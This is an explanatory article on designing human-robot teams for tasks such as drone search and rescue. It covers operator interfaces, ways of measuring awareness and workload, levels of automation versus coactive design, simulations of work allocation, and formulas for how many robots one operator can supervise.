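# Human-Robot Teams: Designing Operator Interfaces, Crews and Concepts of Operations as Autonomy Rises

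## How greater robot autonomy changes the operator's job

A human-robot team, or crew, consists of at least one person and at least one robot that depend on each other to do a shared task. Rescue services use such teams to look for missing people, armies to scout, and inspection firms to photograph buildings. The operator is the person who commands or supervises the robots through an interface, such as a handheld controller, a desk of screens or a headset. Autonomy means that a robot does part of its work without continuous input from the operator. Robots rarely become autonomous in every part of their work at once. A drone may hold its height and steer around trees by itself but be unable to tell a hiker from a boulder.

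Researchers use "autonomy" and "team" in different senses. In *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) reserve "autonomy" for operation without human intervention and call the rest automation. None of the drones described below would fully meet that standard. In *What, Why and When?*, a study for the Swiss defence ministry's technology centre, Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto (2024) question the word "team", which ordinarily suggests solidarity among people. Engineers mostly use it to mean only that each side's work relies on the other's.

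*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) traces the idea of supervising machines to an analogy with a manager, who gives staff general directives and gets summaries back. Its examples were power stations, aircraft and undersea vehicles. Participants in a workshop on military robots, recorded in the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005), expected operators to alternate between the roles of monitor, controller and supervisor. By 2013, the US Department of Defense planned to turn the operator of one vehicle into the manager of several, according to *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013). Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 experts on uncrewed vehicles and concluded that existing interfaces were already straining to support the operation of one vehicle.

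### One search, run three ways

Suppose a rescue service is looking for a lost party of hikers in a wooded valley, with an hour of daylight left.

In the simplest arrangement, one person steers one drone by teleoperation, which is continuous remote control of a robot's movements. The operator works two sticks while watching the drone's camera feed and looking for hikers. Much of the effort goes into working out where the drone is and how to move it. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes how an operator must match the current view to a remembered layout and convert each intended movement into a command that suits the direction the drone is facing. The operator may hit a branch, lose the radio link, forget which slope the drone has already covered, or fly well but miss the hikers. The interface has to provide live video with little delay, the drone's height, heading and battery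 level, and controls that respond immediately.

Piloting a robot is often easier than understanding what its pictures show. Robin Murphy, who headed a robot team at the World Trade Center in September 2001, told the 2004 workshop that people drove all the robots there by remote control. In search and rescue, she said, the robot stands still most of the time while people interpret its pictures. Murphy identified the bottleneck as situation awareness, meaning a person's grasp of what is going on. In her studies, operators with high awareness were nine times as likely to locate a victim as those with low awareness. That figure calls for some caution because experts rated the operators' awareness while watching them perform the task.

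A single robot can also require more than one person. Murphy's practice was to assign two observers to each robot. A field trial in Afghanistan also needed two soldiers, one to control the robot and one to watch the surroundings, and Scott Thayer's robots for searching abandoned mines needed nine operators each. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, explains that US civil rules prohibit one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

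If the operator now gives waypoints (positions on the map) to three drones and the autopilots do the flying in between, the operator's job becomes supervisory control. This means giving goals to machines that act on their own, watching them, and stepping in when needed. Under Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, the computer closes the control loop by sensing the effect of its own actions and correcting them without waiting for the person, who sets the starting conditions and adjusts them now and then. (Their looser definition also covers a computer that only converts commands into detailed actions, or raw data into summaries.) The supervisor's work is a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the valley, that means choosing a slope for each drone, entering the routes, following progress, taking over when a drone drifts towards a power line, and routing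 the next flight further from it. A later list from the HFES, the US professional society for human factors, adds diagnosis as a separate step, which is useful because somebody has to find out why a drone stopped before the operator can help it.

The hardware for this stage is now cheap. *Remote Autonomy for Multiple Small Lowcost UAVs in GNSS-denied Search and Rescue* (2025) describes an Android app that steers a consumer drone around obstacles to a chosen position without satellite navigation, and a ground station that combines data from several drones into one three-dimensional model. The developers had not yet tested the system with first responders, so it is unclear how well one rescuer can manage several drones under pressure.

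A control that works well for flying one drone can be unsuitable for flying three. Michael Goodrich's laboratory compared ways of commanding a small aircraft and found a joystick faster than a touch interface on a handheld computer, with median times of 1.44 and 2.62 seconds respectively. But the operator had to keep a hand on the joystick continuously, whereas the touch interface held the last command until the operator changed it. An operator who must look away to another drone will therefore be better served by the touch interface, even though it is slower.

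Problems can arise while the operator is looking away from a drone. A route that made sense ten minutes ago may now lead into smoke, or two drones may need help at the same time, so that one has to wait. The operator may also make a mode error by misjudging how a drone is being controlled, for instance thinking it is on autopilot when it is hovering for manual commands. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people with heavy control tasks worked well with two drones, while even experienced operators had trouble with three. The interface must now show a common map and every drone's route, condition and control mode, and give the operator a safe way to attend to one drone at a time. FleetScape, a headset interface for inspecting buildings, allows manual flight of only one drone while the others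 continue, hold position or fly home.

At the third stage, the operator sets goals for many drones instead of drawing their routes. Barr and colleagues simulated this with one operator and six drones over a town. The software divides the map into 25 to 50 sub-areas and assigns them to the drones, which sweep them in back-and-forth rows. The operator sets how likely each sub-area is to hold a victim, how high and fast to fly, and two confidence thresholds for the image-recognition software. If the software's confidence that it has found a person exceeds the upper threshold, the drone stops and sends an alert. If the confidence falls between the two thresholds, the drone scans again and sends an alert that expires. The operator decides whether each suspected victim is a person, because such software mistakes tree limbs and rocks for people. The operator also frees stuck drones.

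When robots are more autonomous, operators' typical errors are of judgement and timing. If they set the alert threshold low, they get more false alarms than they can handle, and if they set it high, the drones fly past hikers without reporting them. In the runs that Barr and colleagues examined, operators who left a stuck drone waiting typically found fewer targets, though slow operators may have been less skilled overall. The interface must rank alerts by urgency, show the evidence for each, give a view of the whole search, and let the operator return to manual control.

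Faster missions do not necessarily mean less work for the operator. *UAV-VLRR* (2025) describes a search drone that takes its goal as typed text. Over two test scenes, it finished on average 33.75 per cent faster than an off-the-shelf waypoint autopilot and 54.6 per cent faster than a human pilot. Those gains come from both an easier way of giving instructions and a quicker flight controller, and the averages do not separate the two.

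Six drones that are each assigned their own patch of a valley form a team of individually tasked robots. If drone 4 goes down, somebody must reassign its patch, so the operator needs to know which drone was lost. In a swarm, the operator commands the group ("cover this slope") and the members settle spacing and paths among themselves, so losing one thins the coverage but may require no action. At the 2004 workshop, Robert Hoffman proposed an extreme version, the "scatterbot", in which several robots count as one machine running one shared process. Two FleetScape pilots asked for an arrangement between a team and a swarm, with control groups such as all the drones working on the same building. Large numbers of robots are still hard for people to supervise, however. *GURU* cites field studies in which one person supervised 100 robots of mixed types while measured workload repeatedly crossed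 an overload threshold.

### Measuring awareness and workload

The usual definition of situation awareness, from the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. The direct way to measure it is to freeze a simulation, hide the displays and ask. This is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Xu and colleagues used it with six experienced pilots who supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones. One set of questions shows the levels neatly:

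- Perception: how many drones have stopped working automatically?
- Comprehension: what stopped each of them?
- Projection: how many more are likely to stop within the next minute?

On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots' average score on these questions fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10, and then only slightly further, to 0.61 with 15. But their scores for perception of mission progress, which required them to say which of five buildings had drones at work, rose with fleet size. Freeze-and-ask scores depend on the questions used, and this one may have become easier as the fleet grew, because with 15 drones "all of them" was probably a good guess.

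Total output rose as well. Multiplying the inspection points covered per drone by the number of drones gives roughly 200, 380 and 480 points, on a site with 532. A crew can therefore get more done while its operator understands less of what is happening, which will matter when something fails. Because only six pilots took part, the exact figures deserve little weight.

SAGAT, which freezes the task to question operators, does not suit very short trials, so researchers often use a questionnaire afterwards instead, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). Operators rate the demand on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding (U), and the score is U − (D − S). *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which SAGAT reflected accurate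 knowledge, while SART more closely reflected confidence. It also cites evidence that demand and supply overlap with workload, so a drop in the SART score may partly reflect how busy operators felt.

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person's limited mental and physical capacity. The commonest measure is the Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. It has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. The operator rates each, then goes through all 15 possible pairs and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to the load. The number of times a scale wins is its weight, and the total is

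workload = (sum of weight × rating) ÷ 15.

An operator at the end of the valley search might rate mental demand 80 out of 100 (weight 5), time pressure 70 (weight 4), effort 60 (weight 3), frustration 40 (weight 2), performance 30 (weight 1; a high rating means doing badly) and physical demand 10 (weight 0). The weighted ratings add up to 970, and dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a score of about 65. A plain average of the six ratings would be 48. The ratings are weighted because people mean different things by workload. According to the NASA manual, an earlier version of the method greatly reduced the differences between raters.

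Operators complete questionnaires after the event, so their answers don't show exactly when workload peaked. A secondary task can help. The experimenter gives the operator a small extra job, such as responding to a light or a radio call, and treats slow or missed responses as a sign that the main task has used up the operator's spare capacity. The extra job adds to the workload, which makes it awkward in real operations. Physiological sensors record heart rate, pupil size or brain activity without interrupting anyone, but heat, exertion and fear also affect some of these signals. Because each method has limitations, careful studies combine them.

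Wang and colleagues used SART and the Task Load Index to measure awareness and workload in 18 people who monitored a simulated self-driving car or drone as up to three other vehicles approached it. Participants reported lower awareness and higher workload with the drone. Hazards could approach the drone from 14 positions at three heights, but the car from only eight positions at ground level, so the result may reflect the more crowded airspace as much as the type of vehicle. A vest that vibrated on the side of the danger raised rated awareness without raising workload.

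### Why autonomy does not simply remove work

Armed forces want more autonomy partly to relieve people of the overload of operating many robots, Rickli and colleagues report, and the US Air Force has worried in particular about drone data overwhelming pilots. With autonomy, operators no longer have to steer. The classic account of the work they still have is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks.

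Bainbridge described a designer who considers people unreliable and so automates whatever can be automated. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, however poorly those tasks fit together. In practice, this means monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

Greater autonomy makes it harder for an operator to take over. Manual skill fades without use, so a pilot who has mostly watched for a year may overcorrect and then be unable to tell whether the drone or their own stick inputs are causing the wobble. Operators are called on when something is already wrong, and the job then needs more skill than average. They also have little time to understand the situation. Bainbridge noted that plant operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but a rescuer who has to respond to an alert about drone 5 has only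 seconds.

Monitoring is also hard. People cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens, so designers add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. A drone that leans further into a rising wind holds its position until it has no spare thrust. These problems led Bainbridge to her last irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on operator training.

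Her paper argues from other people's studies and has limits, some of which she stated herself. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive. A quadcopter that can hover or land in a field therefore avoids much of the problem, unlike a large aircraft over a town. She also cited a cockpit experiment in which an autopilot improved control in a complex setting, although manual control had been better for a single simple loop. She opposed leaving people only the tasks left over after automation, but accepted that automation helps when the load is high.

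Later evidence mostly fits. In US Army trials described at the 2004 workshop, experimental ground vehicles drove themselves for 93 to 96 per cent of the distance but only about 88 per cent of the time. People therefore handled a larger share of the time than of the distance, as one would expect if robots need help in difficult places. Wang and colleagues describe how long periods of routine weaken attention before a rare hazard suddenly demands all of it. Their own experiment, however, introduced the hazard zone after about ten seconds, so it tested the sudden demand but not the effect of a long routine. Cook and Smallman warn that adding software to monitor the automation gives the operator one more system to monitor. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend on technology, found that the ironies had persisted despite large gains in speed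 and reliability.

### The order of the design decisions

If the tasks left over from automation make a bad job, designers have to plan the operator's job deliberately. They begin by dividing the work between people and robots, because that division sets how often each robot will need a person and for how long. Those two quantities largely determine fan-out, the number of robots one operator can handle with acceptable performance. Fan-out sets the minimum crew size, but the crew usually needs to be larger because people also have to interpret images and keep watch for the soldier using the controller.

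Designers need to define people's roles before they can decide what each screen should show and what commands it should accept. Participants in the 2004 workshop's closing discussion asked for a command language natural to the operator and precise enough for the robot, and for displays that give everyone in the crew the same picture. A bored or overtrusting operator may not look at even a clear display, so designers need to plan separately how operators will notice trouble and step in. If operators cannot step in quickly enough, the crew has to work with fewer robots, even if an earlier estimate allowed for more.

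The concept of operations is the document that records these choices. It specifies who uses the system, for what, in which steps, with what authority, and what happens when things fail. For the valley, it would specify who may send a drone below the treetops and what the other five do while the operator examines a suspected hiker. A model of the crew needs these rules because whether alerts queue for one person or go to whoever is free can change how long a stuck drone waits, and so whether the search finishes before dark. Experimenters can then use the model's predictions to choose which crew sizes and failure rates to test on people. If people do worse than the model, the cause may go as far back as how the work was divided.

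## Dividing the work between people and robots

Designers have two main methods for deciding who does what. Levels of automation rank how much of a decision the machine takes over from the person. Coactive design starts with what people and robots need from each other while they work. Suppose a ground robot is searching a damaged house for survivors. It has a camera and a laser scanner but no arm, and its operator watches the video from outside with a half-second delay. The robot reaches an open doorway with something hanging across it, and the operator, the robot or both must decide whether it can get through.

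### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set out the best-known scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Divers were near their depth limits and nobody could yet build a fully autonomous submersible, so their laboratory at MIT looked for ways to add modest computer help to remote control. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later reworded the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In outline, their version runs:

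| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Recommends one and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request |
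| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, disregarding the person |

These ten levels describe a single decision, but most jobs involve more than deciding. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided tasks into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Automation can be high at one stage and low at another.

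A designer using the model starts with a provisional level of automation for each stage. The robot at the doorway might acquire information at a high level, since its scanner measures the gap without help, and analyse it at a middle level by marking on the video where it would fit. The designer might pick level 5 for the choice of action, so that the robot proposes going through and waits for approval. If the operator approves, the robot drives itself through.

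Next, the designer considers how this arrangement would affect the operator's workload and awareness of the situation, and whether the operator would be tempted to approve without looking or would lose driving skill. If those effects seem tolerable, the designer then checks how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong choice would be. A robot jammed in the only doorway could block the rescuers behind it, which is a reason to keep requiring the operator's approval. In a warehouse with six other doors, level 7 would probably be acceptable.

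### The dispute over levels

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) object in *Coactive Design* that designers who allocate work this way treat each task as something to hand over whole. They borrow the linguist Herbert Clark's contrast between playing a solo and playing a duet. The notes may be the same, but duet players must also coordinate with each other, and a list of who plays which part leaves out that extra work. Adjustable autonomy, which lets the level of autonomy change during a mission, does not remove the difficulty, because designers must still work out what to adjust, when, and how the change will affect everyone else's work.

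The objection is only partly fair to the scale's inventors. In the 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory already distinguished between trading control, where the person hands a task to the computer, and sharing it, where both work on the task at once. Levels 5 and 6 also describe an exchange between person and machine, but they don't specify what the exchange must contain. An operator who has an "approve" button but no picture of the doorway is working at level 5, yet only adds delay.

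Researchers also disagree about whether levels of automation predict anything useful. The human-factors researcher David Kaber questioned their value to designers, and Wickens (2017) defended them in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*. Wickens bases his case on a trade-off in which routine performance tends to improve and workload to fall as the degree of automation (counting both stage and level) rises, while awareness and the ability to cope with a failure get worse. He holds that simplifying parts of this model and elaborating others can answer some of Kaber's concerns. Jamieson and Skraaning largely side with Kaber. They argue that the supporting evidence comes too often from constrained, artificial tasks, and that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

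Levels of automation are a compact way to record how much authority a machine has over one decision, and a designer who knows the trade-off will at least ask what happens when the automation fails. But the dispute gives little reason to trust a level to predict how well a particular crew will perform.

### Coactive design

Johnson, of the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), and his co-authors start from capacity, which is all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or robot needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that lacks some of this capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of relationships through which team members make up for such gaps or simply help each other do better.

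Some of these relationships are "hard", meaning that the job cannot proceed without them. For example, a robot with no arm needs somebody else to open a closed door. Others are "soft", meaning that the help is optional, as when a colleague mentions that it has started to rain or that they are running late. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they handle soft relationships.

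To support either kind, the designer has to meet three requirements, each of which applies to people and machines alike:

- Observability: team members can see the relevant parts of each other's status, and what each knows about the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability: each one's actions are regular enough for the others to rely on when planning their own.
- Directability: each can influence what the others do, by an order, a suggestion or a warning.

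Too much information can be as harmful as too little. The designer needs enough to support the relationships the team will use, and works out how much that is with an interdependence analysis table.

The left-hand columns of the table break the task into subtasks and list the capacities each one needs. The designer then lists the possible teams, naming who performs the work and who supports, and rates every cell with a colour. For a performer, green means able to do the work, yellow means able but not fully reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means no capacity. For a supporter, green means that help would improve efficiency, yellow means that it would improve reliability, orange means that the performer cannot manage without it, and red means that the supporter cannot help.

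For the robot at the doorway, the table might look like this:

| Capacity needed | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure the opening | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge whether the hanging material will give way | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Steer through the gap | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Confirm that the robot is through and has not snagged | Yellow | Yellow | Orange | Orange |

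The operator cannot judge centimetres from video, so would need the scanner's help to measure by eye. Steering is red for operator support because corrections arrive half a second late. An operator driving alone could still creep forward and stop, at some risk of clipping the frame. When nobody can help a robot with a step, engineers have to make the robot reliable at that step. Johnson and colleagues faced this with a walking robot whose operator could do little about its balance over a delayed link, and they put a large share of their effort into the walking software.

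The second row gives the designer a choice. The scanner may not distinguish a curtain from a sheet of plywood, while the operator may recognise the curtain at once. If the designer uses that ability, the interface must support it in three ways. The operator must be able to see the obstacle, preferably with the measured width and the robot's estimate beside it (observability). The robot must reliably stop and request help when its estimate is uncertain, and the operator must know what it will do if no answer comes (predictability). The operator's answer must change what the robot does next (directability).

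A very similar example in *Coactive Design* comes from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on collaborative control, which met these requirements with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If the person took too long to reply, the robot decided for itself. Other layouts could meet the same requirements.

The last step is to check how the new arrangement affects the rest of the table, because a remedy can create new dependencies. A blind person with a guide dog gets help finding the way but must direct the dog. Similarly, the robot with a question button depends on an operator who may be busy with another machine. The designer would have to add a way to show that a question is waiting, or reconsider whether the robot should ask at all.

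### Coactive design in a robot contest

The IHMC team used the method in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a simulated contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Twenty-six teams operated a humanoid robot over a link with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and drive a vehicle, five times each. IHMC came first with 52 of 60 points and the runner-up scored 39, even though both teams' robots fell 12 times.

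Winning a contest is weak evidence for a design method, since the teams also differed in talent, software and much else. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with their interface features without the method. Their account of one feature, a recorded script for grasping the hose, is more informative because the same team tried several versions. At first the script ran from start to finish. It often failed because the robot could not verify its own grip and the operator had no chance to check it. The team then let the operator preview and step through the actions, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five hose runs, the team used 50 scripts, half of them without intervention, and recovered from all eight that failed.

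The team also kept a manual control for moving the arm joint by joint. Operators used it for only one per cent of arm commands and gave the rest by dragging a virtual arm on the screen. But if a designer had removed the manual control to tidy the interface, three of the five runs would have failed.

### Testing autonomy without coordination

Two years before *Coactive Design* appeared, the same group tested its central claim in an experiment. In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) predicted that if designers neglected coordination, making a machine more autonomous would help a team only up to a point. The person would have less managing to do but would find it harder to tell what the machine was doing, a problem the researchers call opacity.

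The test was a computer game, Blocks World for Teams. A person and a software agent each moved a figure around nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. Neither could see the other, or any block outside the room they were in. Twenty-four students played once under each of four conditions:

1. The person ordered every step, such as going to a room or picking up a block.
2. One command covered several steps, such as going to a room and entering it.
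3. The person could tell the agent to find a colour, and the agent chose where to look.
4. The person only started the agent, which then made every decision itself.

The agent always carried out its orders correctly, which was meant to rule out errors caused by trusting a faulty machine. Its only messages were reports that it had finished a task. The researchers ranked the four conditions by autonomy, relying partly on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

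As predicted, players found the agent less demanding to manage but harder to follow as its autonomy rose. Both trends were statistically significant, with test statistics of 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity against a threshold of 7.8. Sixty-three per cent of players thought condition 3 had produced the best team, against 17 per cent for condition 4, which was full autonomy. One player explained that the agent in condition 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

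The evidence on performance is much weaker. Average completion time was longer in condition 4 than in condition 3, but the differences between conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a typical coordination error added perhaps 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues point out that 20 of the 24 players (83 per cent) did not achieve their fastest time with the fully autonomous agent, but with four conditions one would expect 18 (75 per cent) by chance.

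Errors fit the prediction better. The agent blocked the person from entering a room far more often in condition 4, and the two players wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour almost only in that condition. They duplicated work because condition 4 was the only one in which the agent could choose a block without telling its partner. Half of the lost blocks also came from condition 4, though only ten were lost in all.

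The experiment therefore shows that a silent, independent partner is hard to follow and gets in the way. It does not show that greater autonomy made the teams slower. It also did not test a fully autonomous agent that announces what it is about to fetch, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer. If such an agent had done well, silence would clearly have been the problem. The researchers believe the findings will generalise, citing studies of human teams and their own field exercises. That is plausible, but a two-player game with a flawless agent cannot establish how large the effect would be for a rescue crew whose robots get stuck.

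A later experiment suggests what the missing communication might contain. In *RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe 12 people who played the same game in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they told each other was progress reports and news about where blocks were, none of it strictly necessary to finish. When the order of the blocks became more complicated, progress reports came to dominate. The researchers treat the frequency of these messages as a sign of their importance, but they report no comparison with teams that went without them.

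### From one robot to a Marine fireteam

The contest entry involved one operator and one robot. Zach's (2016) thesis for an experimental Marine Corps programme, *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design*, extended the method to a fireteam of four Marines with air and ground vehicles on a reconnaissance mission. Zach chose coactive design largely because of the IHMC team's record in DARPA's contests, so the programme's interest is not independent evidence that the method works.

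Zach organised the tables around the six steps that all Marines learn for preparing and leading a mission, from the first plan to supervising its execution. He also made separate tables for six mission profiles: Marines alone, an aircraft alone, a ground vehicle alone, Marines with an aircraft, Marines with a ground vehicle, and all three together. These profiles give the crew alternatives if, for example, the aircraft has to turn back. Earlier researchers in the programme had written worksheets of the tasks involved. When Zach transferred these into the tables, he found that essential capacities were missing and added them. The result was a list of design requirements, which he did not test with Marines in the field.

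The fireteam tables had left open what to tell commanders further up, who don't work close to the mixed team as its members do but still need to know, in less detail, what it is doing. Fout and Ploski (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, proposed what information should pass upwards and how to measure whether it is useful. They wanted the Marine Corps to judge a machine by the same kind of written standard as a Marine, so that a unit could tell whether adding the machine had improved the team.

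### Simulating a division of work

An interdependence table can show that a robot will need help at a doorway, but not that two robots will reach doorways at the same moment or that the operator will be busy when they do. *Computational Methodology for the Allocation of Work and Interaction in Human-Robot Teams* (IJtsma, Ma and colleagues, 2019) adds time to the analysis with a three-phase method.

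In the first phase, the designer lists every action in the mission together with the information and equipment it needs. An action that uses the result of another must wait for it, and two actions that need the same tool cannot overlap. The designer looks for clusters of closely linked actions and proposes several ways of dividing them among the crew. Each division creates extra work. Robots cannot be held responsible for their mistakes, so a person must either monitor a robot throughout an action or confirm the result afterwards. For actions that two crew members do together, the method uses a distinction from coactive design between help that is required and help that only improves reliability.

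The second phase is a simulation that steps through the actions, delaying any whose tools, information or people are not yet available. It automatically adds the commanding, monitoring and confirming, along with trips to fetch equipment. In the third phase, the designer compares the divisions of work by mission length, idle time, number of tasks, messages exchanged and items handed over.

In the worked example, two astronauts, a humanoid robot, a robotic arm and a small free-flying robot inspect and repair panels, filters and wiring outside a spacecraft, while mission control supervises the free-flyer with a ten-second delay. When each team member had one complete function, such as replacing filters, the simulated mission took 86 minutes. Grouping actions by shared tools and information reduced that to 81 minutes. Doing as much work as possible in parallel reduced it to 71 minutes but required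 the most messages and handovers.

The largest saving came from changing how the astronaut outside supervised the robot, without reassigning any repair tasks. In the 86-minute version, the astronaut had to control and watch the robot while it replaced a panel, which delayed inspections that others were waiting for. When the astronaut instead gave the robot its commands beforehand and checked the result afterwards, the mission took 63 minutes and the crew needed 13 per cent fewer information exchanges. How a person supervises a robot can therefore matter more than which of them does the task. IJtsma and colleagues tried this change only on the first division of work, so the parallel division might have become even faster with it.

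All these figures come from simulated workers who never make mistakes and finish every action in the expected time. The paper defends that simplification for early design because a delay that appears even with perfect workers must come from the work itself, so training can't remove it. Since real workers are not perfect, the 63 minutes is better read as a comparison with the other arrangements than as a forecast. The approach can compare thousands of designs in seconds, but people still have to try the few that look best.

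Later research has focused on crews that change their division of work as they go. IJtsma, in *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams*, argues that designers should allow for several strategies from the start, because no single plan will fit all the conditions a crew meets in space or a disaster zone. *A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* describes software that automates more of the search for a strategy. The software works out the possible allocations for a team, simulates them and uses optimisation to choose among them, in place of rules of thumb and long series of trials with people.

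IJtsma and Hargis (2025), in *A Network-Based Framework for Modeling and Analyzing Human–Robot Coordination Strategies*, criticise existing design frameworks for either giving a fixed picture of the work, as static tables do, or supporting decisions only once the robots are running. They propose using networks to model the different strategies people and robots could use to work together. They start from a finding in field studies that as crews receive more capable robots, those robots need more ability to cooperate with the people whose problem they are there to solve.

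## Estimating how many robots one operator can supervise

Once designers have divided the work, they can estimate fan-out, or how many robots one operator can handle. Suppose each drone in the valley search can work alone for an average of 120 seconds before it needs help, and the operator takes 20 seconds to fix the problem. Under the standard formula, one operator can handle seven drones. Accounting for the time drones spend waiting for the operator lowers the estimate to about four.

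### From activity time to fan-out

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple ratio:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time.

Activity time starts with a command and ends when the robot stops making progress or receives another command. Interaction time includes looking over all the robots and picking one, recalling what it was doing, working out what to do about its problem, and then entering the command. In Olsen and Wood's experience, entering the command is a minor part of that time when there are several robots.

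The more familiar formula uses neglect time. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, pictured a robot's effectiveness as a curve that falls from the moment its operator looks away. Neglect time is how long the curve takes to drop below an acceptable minimum. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is then interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time). For the valley drones, that is 20 ÷ 140, or one-seventh. Fan-out is the inverse:

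fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

With the drones' figures, 120 ÷ 20 + 1 = 7.

The two formulas can disagree slightly if a robot stops working while the operator deals with it. If the drones go on searching during the interaction, their activity time is 140 seconds and both formulas give 7. If they hover, their activity time is 120 seconds and Olsen and Wood's ratio gives 6, while the other formula still gives 7. This is because the "+ 1" counts the robot that has the operator's attention as working.

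Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots in random places, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept going. These times consistently overestimated how long people would leave the robots alone. Operators anticipated dead ends and redirected robots early, and they often gave a robot only short errands because they did not trust it with long ones. Activity time, which the researchers could read from a log of commands and movements, fitted the data better.

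They measured fan-out by giving people far more robots than they could use and counting how many were moving on average. (The alternative is to add robots one at a time until performance levels off, which takes many more trials.) Eight people at a time raced each other, for prizes, to find 10 targets in a simulated maze with 18 robots available. Every robot had the same controls, but some stopped at the first obstacle, some bounced off it, and some planned a way round. If the formula was right, dividing activity time by fan-out should give about the same "interaction effort" for all three kinds:

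| Robot's response to an obstacle | Average fan-out | Average activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounces off | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plans a way round | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |

The efforts did not differ significantly. Fan-out for the planning robots rose to 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles, so a fan-out figure measured in one setting may not hold in another.

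This result supports the formula less than it seems to, because the average number of moving robots must equal the average activity time multiplied by the rate at which people give commands. Interaction effort is therefore the average gap between commands, whether or not the operator was busy throughout that gap. The races did show that people gave commands at about the same pace to clever robots as to simple ones. Interaction effort can also be used to detect a bad interface, since it rose by 25 to 46 per cent when a lower screen resolution forced people to scroll around the maze.

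Interaction time depends partly on fan-out. As Olsen and Wood slowed the bouncing robots in another race, fan-out rose from 1.62 to 4.44 and interaction effort rose from 2.53 to 3.51. They attribute the increase in effort to the extra work of monitoring more robots and switching between them. If the drones' 20-second interactions lengthened by a similar 39 per cent, they would take about 28 seconds, and fan-out would fall from 7 to 5.3.

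High fan-out is not a goal in itself. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down, which doesn't help if the task is to reach somebody quickly. The task may also have room for only a few robots. In Olsen and Wood's early tests, all the robots started in one corner and only a few could get to the edge of the unexplored area, so fan-out was low however many robots the operator could have handled. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found the same limit, called task saturation, when several operators worked together.

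### Adding the time robots spend waiting

A drone that needs help may not get it at once, because the operator is busy with another drone or has not noticed. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added both delays to the bottom of the fraction:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1.

If a valley drone spends an average of 15 seconds in the queue and 10 seconds unnoticed, its operator's fan-out is 120 ÷ (20 + 15 + 10) + 1, or about 3.7.

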